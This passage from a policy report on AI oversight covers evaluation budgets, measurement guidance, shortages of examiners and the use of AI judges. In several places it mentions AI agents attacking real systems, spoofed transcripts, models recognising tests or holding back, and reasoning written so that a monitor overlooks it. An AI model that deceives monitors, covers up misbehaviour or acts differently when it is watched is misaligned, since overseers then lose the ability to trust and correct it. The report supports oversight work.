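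The amount spent on a test has a surprisingly large effect on the results. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks and varied how much text each could process during an attack. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models have since completed one of AISI's attack simulations from start to finish. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

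A penetration tester also finds more with more time, and contracts normally state how many days the client bought. AI evaluators could immediately do the same by stating the budget next to every score. But they can't easily predict how a better-funded attacker would fare, because nobody knows at what budget attacks stop finding more.

### Guidance on measurement

Governments have started to publish guidance on running these tests. NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers automated tests of language models. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, added advice for third-party evaluators in *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, explain why the test measures it, run several trials of each question and report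 the uncertainty. If a model grades the answers, people should check a sample of the grades. Evaluators should also report any sign that a model recognised the test, but shouldn't treat a lack of signs as proof that it didn't.

The most concrete advice is about tuning. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings until a model performs well, and if they do this on the same questions they report, the score comes out too high. The network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. This is sound, but it makes the final score imprecise when the test is small. A set of 250 questions leaves about 50 for the final score, and if the model gets 80% of those right, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

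The document leaves out red-teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, and refers readers elsewhere for much of the advice on agents. The agreed guidance therefore covers exam-like tests, and evaluators looking for deception or sabotage have to work out most of the method themselves. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next. Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators publish their methods as fully as they can but withhold dangerous material, such as working jailbreaks, much as security researchers do when they write up a serious flaw.

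In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It added that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI wants to help the industry agree on better practices, which could later become formal standards, but it doesn't propose any requirements.

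### Which security practices transfer

| Security practice | Use in AI testing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test networks, live monitoring and written scope | Transfers directly | An agent under test can damage real systems |
| Threat models | Transfers directly for misuse; needs change for alignment | In alignment tests the model itself is the suspect, as a disloyal employee would be |
| Steps that let others repeat a finding | Needs change | The evaluator also has to report how often the behaviour appeared, and with what budget and tools |
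| Retesting after a fix | Needs change | The retest needs new scenarios, since the model may have learned the old ones |
| Treating a system's behaviour in the test as its normal behaviour | Does not transfer | A model may recognise the test or hold back |
| Looking for one successful attack | Does not transfer to social harms | Persuasion and similar effects appear only across many people |

AISI has already applied the practices in the first row directly, without needing a new science of AI. After its agents attacked real systems in July, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, before resuming most of its testing: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them.

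Sinha and colleagues are therefore right about how to conduct a test, and their argument covers most work on jailbreaks and attacks on products. It helps much less with interpreting a test in which nothing went wrong. For that, evaluators need statistics and experimental design, and more careful conclusions than "no sabotage found". They might report, for example, that a model did not sabotage its task in any of 300 different scenarios, but mentioned being tested in 40 of them. They would add that the upper bound of about 1% on its rate of sabotage applies only to similar situations, and only if the model doesn't behave better when it suspects a test.

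## Which shortage limits oversight most

Someone has to write those 300 scenarios, and the company has to let them run the tests. Overseeing an AI company takes skilled people, enough access and time, agreed criteria, independence and valid tests. More of one seldom makes up for too little of another. Ten extra evaluators, for example, don't help if the company won't give them access. The scarcest of the five therefore limits how much oversight is possible.

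### Too few people, or too few posts

METR offers the best evidence that a shortage of people limits oversight most, because it has money and still can't hire enough staff. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of talent was holding it back. METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Barnes wanted a team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions METR could study, particularly about models' internal reasoning.

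Salaries that high suggest that qualified people exist but work somewhere else. According to METR's *Careers* page, its base pay is competitive with that of the top AI companies, but METR can't offer shares. Its president, Chris Painter, thinks more employees of those companies might join if there were clear rules for oversight. Many of the people METR does hire were already working in AI safety, so some of its growth takes people away from other safety work.

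Government institutes show how much depends on the employer.

| Organisation | Staff | Money | Pay and hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 35 | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Up to $503,000; can't fill its posts |
| UK institute (AISI) | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Advertising a post in August 2026 |
| US institute (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Six teams | About $15 million in 2026 | Federal pay stops at about $250,000; no team hiring in September 2026 |

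The AI Security Institute has recruited people from industry, universities and nonprofits, so a government can build a large team. Its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) shows that it was still hiring in August. At the US institute, now called CAISI, no team was hiring at the end of September. The federal pay limit given in the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* is about half of METR's top offer.

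The US institute's first problem is its budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the institute needs at least $84 million a year to do all its work under the administration's AI plan. IFP puts the cost of each technical employee at about $350,000, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for 43 of them and nothing else. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what the institute would need.

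Money wouldn't solve all of the institute's problems. In June, US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior officials about reports that the institute had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. If those reports were right, a larger staff would do little to inform the public.

The recruitment problem also affects auditors who would work under new laws. Irwin found in November that too few people had the skills for a regime as demanding as the one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training more might take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that very few people could answer the technical questions and the related questions about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but not an impossible one.

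The size of the shortage depends partly on how broad an auditor's expertise has to be. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team should include every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. By that standard, even six excellent alignment researchers would make a poor audit team, because the team would also need people who have run large training systems, most of whom work for the companies.

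The fellowships supply plenty of beginners, but the field lacks experienced people who will give up company shares. It also lacks employers with the budget to supervise beginners until they gain experience.

### Who gains from talk of a shortage

Organisations that sold training had an interest in large estimates of the security workforce gap, and claims that AI evaluators are in short supply need similar care. Such claims help fellowships attract funding and evaluators attract recruits. They can also help AI companies, because legislators who hear that there aren't enough auditors may postpone requiring companies to hire them. Irwin's sources have interests too. Frazier teaches some of the skills that auditors need, and AVERI would have more influence if audits became common.

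Barnes's statement is more credible than most, because telling donors that money isn't the problem makes it harder to raise money. METR's pay offers are better evidence, since they show how much METR will spend to hire people. But the offers come from one employer with high standards, and they don't show how many people could do a simpler part of the work.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) take the opposite view in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They argue that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that oversight lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. They think the FRONTIER Act would create a market that attracts engineers and auditors. Both advocate the licensed verifiers that the act would establish, so they have a stake in the answer too.

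The two views conflict less than they seem to. Painter also expects the field to grow quickly once industry or government sets clear rules. A legal requirement could draw people out of the companies, but newcomers wouldn't have time to gain five years' experience before it took effect.

### How many examiners six companies would need

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose each of six companies has one full audit and three risk evaluations a year, which is about what the Massachusetts bill would require. That makes 24 engagements. If each takes six people eight weeks, the total is:

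24 × 6 × 8 = 1,152 person-weeks

If each examiner works 44 weeks a year, the work needs about 26 full-time staff. Six permanent assessors at each of the six companies, as METR has at Anthropic, would add 36 and bring the total to 62.

Six people for eight weeks is an assumption, and real engagements vary widely. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. Apollo's plan for OpenAI uses six people for four months, or roughly 100 person-weeks. The 24 engagements would require two examiners if they were all like METR's and about 55 if they were all like Apollo's, not counting any permanent assessors.

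A lack of money is unlikely to prevent anyone from hiring 62 examiners. If every examiner earned METR's top salary, and overheads brought the total to 1.8 times salaries, as IFP assumes, they would cost about $56 million a year. METR raised more than that in six months, though those commitments may have to last longer than a year.

People able to lead an engagement are harder to find. One leader could run five eight-week engagements in a year, so 24 engagements need five leaders. Adding one for each permanent team brings the total to 11. AI companies could hire away three of them in a month, leaving a quarter of the work without anyone to direct it.

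Each company also has more than one important model. If each has three, and each model needs its own three risk evaluations, the number of engagements rises to 6 × (1 + 9) = 60, and the staff needed rises to 65, or 101 with the permanent assessors.

Suppose the companies still admit only six examiners and let them test each model for only one week before release. A risk evaluation then gets 6 person-weeks instead of 48, while the yearly audits still get eight weeks.

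| Assumption | Engagements | Person-weeks | Full-time staff | With 36 permanent assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per company | 24 | 1,152 | 26 | 62 |
| Three models per company | 60 | 2,880 | 65 | 101 |
| Three models, one-week tests | 60 | 612 | 14 | 50 |

In the last row, the staff shortage seems to disappear only because the companies have cut the examination to about a fifth of its planned size. Hiring more people wouldn't restore the full examination. Even if a company admitted 48 people for that week, they couldn't do eight weeks' work in it, because examiners often need the result of one test before they can design the next.

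The number of examiners determines how long the test window can be before staff, rather than access, becomes the limit. Thirty-five examiners can supply 35 × 44 = 1,540 person-weeks. In the three-model case, the yearly audits use 288 of these, and each week of testing uses another 324 across the 54 risk evaluations. The examiners therefore run out of time when the test window reaches about four weeks, and access is the limit only if companies allow less than that.

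This calculation assumes that engagements are spread evenly over the year. If four companies released models in the same month, examiners would be short-staffed that month and might have little to do the next. Permanent assessors ease this problem because they don't need to wait for a release.

### What examiners can do with short visits

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how little time investigators can have. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's investigators were at OpenAI for six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack. At thirty seconds each, one person would need nearly 15 working weeks to read the messages.

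Still, a short visit can be productive if the access is good. The METR employee who spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks, and they also found several new vulnerabilities. These were narrow tasks with a clear target, not full audits.

More documents don't always help either. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given nothing, and that auditors primarily need access to people. An employee can often explain in ten minutes what the records leave unclear, but may also be wrong or loyal to the company, so the auditor needs the records to check the explanation.

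### Criteria, independence and valid tests

Cotra makes the best case that missing criteria limit oversight most, arguing that companies' claims are still too vague to check. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort verifying those claims and more producing evidence about whether anyone could lose control of AI. They would form a hypothesis and look for several ways to test it, as scientists do, and shared standards would come later.

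Experts in a broader survey also gave criteria some priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank work on AI security. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh in importance, and specifications for the best red-teaming came second in cost-effectiveness. None of the ten most important items was about training more people. But the ranking covered both oversight and the protection of AI from thieves and attackers. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and they disclosed that the company could profit from the recommendations.

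Cotra's own proposal is also evidence that criteria aren't the main limit. Investigators can find out what a model did, whether a monitor works, or whether the company missed something without an agreed definition of "safe enough". A regulator does need that definition to approve or reject a model.

Gyges makes the strongest complaint about independence, objecting both to METR's social ties and to Anthropic's ability to revoke whatever authority METR has over it. An evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, told Krywko that giving auditors desks beside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over a risk threshold shows that such deference isn't inevitable, but nobody can observe the criticisms an evaluator withholds.

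Stricter independence rules would also make the shortage of people worse. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left for METR. A one-year waiting period for such moves would reduce the risk of bias but keep someone with rare knowledge out of the work during that time. Elon Musk has instead suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. His plan would supply plenty of experts, but they would be competitors with reasons to steal ideas or exaggerate flaws.

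For alignment evaluation, the lack of valid tests may be the most serious limit in the long run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. Transluce found in August that models change their behaviour according to who they think is asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. An embedded assessor with a company account might therefore see a slightly more careful model than the public does. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

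But examiners didn't need better tests to find most of what they learned in 2026. The evidence of the break-ins was in transcripts, server logs and an old wiki's edit history, and finding it required someone with permission and time to look.

### Access first, then experienced people

The evidence supports the following order for December 2026, though the first two places are close.

| Rank | Shortage | Why it ranks here | How soon it could ease |
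|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access and time | Without them, the other four are no use | Weeks if a company agrees; years if it takes a law |
| 2 | Experienced people | METR can't staff even its present work as it would like | Months for security tasks; several years for leaders |
| 3 | Valid tests | They limit what anyone can conclude about alignment | Unknown |
| 4 | Agreed criteria | Regulators need them more than investigators do | Probably years |
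| 5 | Independence | Its absence affects trust more than the amount of work done | About a year, with new funding |

Lack of access limits oversight most because only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have announced teams of evaluators working inside the company, and OpenAI's four agreements are narrow pilots. At Anthropic, where METR has the widest access, the main limit is probably already a shortage of people. If all six companies offered the same access, they would need 36 permanent assessors, one more than METR's entire staff. The shortage of experienced people would then limit oversight most, and a law like the Massachusetts bill would have the same effect.

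Someone who cares mainly about whether models are secretly disloyal could reasonably put valid tests first, because even a hundred examiners with full access couldn't rule out disloyalty with today's methods. But those examiners could find weak monitors, broken promises and unreported incidents, which is good reason not to wait for better tests.

### Retraining, phased laws and pooled funding

Security testers are the quickest source of new staff. Attacking a company's monitors, checking that test networks are isolated and reconstructing an incident all resemble work they already do. With a few months of training on how models behave, many could probably do these tasks under supervision. That would leave alignment researchers more time for work that only they can do.

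Academics could help with measurement. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how much a model's answers vary with the prompt. A statistician or experimental psychologist could design a test that does, without knowing how to train a frontier model. A professor could contribute for a few weeks a year, without leaving the university, through the consortia that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. These academics can't replace people who have seen large training runs go wrong, so evaluators will still have to hire some staff from AI companies.

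A phased law would give evaluators time to train staff. In the first year, it could require only the six yearly audits, which need about seven full-time staff under the assumptions above. Risk evaluations of each company's most capable model could follow in the second year, raising the number to 26, and evaluations of the other models in the third, raising it to 65. Employers could then hire juniors in the first year, knowing there would be work for them in the third. Someone would also need to check the auditors from the start, because compulsory card scans produced dozens of scanning companies and many poor scans.

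Jacobs and Beyer's plan for the government to fill in meanwhile makes sense only if the US institute gets the money to hire again.

Pooled funding would do more for examiners' independence than for staffing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has raised the idea of paying for audits from a common industry fund. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts free use of models from six AI developers. If six companies split the $56 million annual cost of 62 highly paid examiners, each would pay a little over $9 million, which is small for companies of their size. They could set up the fund within months, but it would help only if someone other than the companies chose the examiners and no company could stop paying after a bad report.

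LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to examine the developer carefully. But Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Insurers would therefore have to hire the same scarce experts, so compulsory insurance would probably increase demand for examiners before it improved the examiners' incentives.

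### Using AI to test AI

Automation could relieve the shortage of people faster than any training programme. The best AI agent in Lin and colleagues' experiment beat most of the professionals, and models have improved a great deal since. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing some tasks that would take people weeks. AI can also read far more than any team could. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about eight million hours, or a year's work for more than 4,500 full-time staff. With such tools, an auditor could make good use of Chiodo's million documents.

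AI is most dependable as a tester when a person or a simple program can check the result. For example, an agent that reports breaking into a server can show a file it stole. False reports of flaws waste time, but trying to reproduce the flaw exposes them. Evaluators could therefore automate much of their cyber testing now, provided the agents stay inside isolated networks.

It is much harder to check an AI judge that finds no deception in a transcript. Suppose the judge reviews 300 trials and flags none. If it catches every bad act, the true rate is probably below about 1%, as in the earlier calculation. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 2%. With a detection rate of d, the calculation becomes:

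highest plausible rate ≈ 1% ÷ d

If a model can write its reasoning so that the judge overlooks what it did, d could be close to zero, and the clean result would mean almost nothing. The monitor made this kind of mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's belief that everything was simulated. Noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined after the Hugging Face incident were spoofed, so even a perfect judge would have read some false records. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and that companies should protect their tools for observing agents as critical security infrastructure.

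A company's own model, when used as a judge, may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, especially if both had similar training. Using a competitor's model reduces that risk, but many developers train on similar data, so two judges that agree may be wrong for the same reason.

Evaluators can estimate d by secretly mixing in transcripts known to contain bad behaviour and counting how many the judge catches. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts it passes. Both checks take skilled staff and have to be repeated whenever the judge or the tested model changes.

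Even successful automation would leave most of the jobs in place. If AI did half the work in the 24 engagements, the staff needed for them would fall from 26 to 13, and the total would fall from 62 to 49. The 36 permanent assessors would still have to question employees, notice what a manager avoids mentioning and decide when to disagree with the company in public. The remaining jobs would need more experience than the ones AI had taken over.
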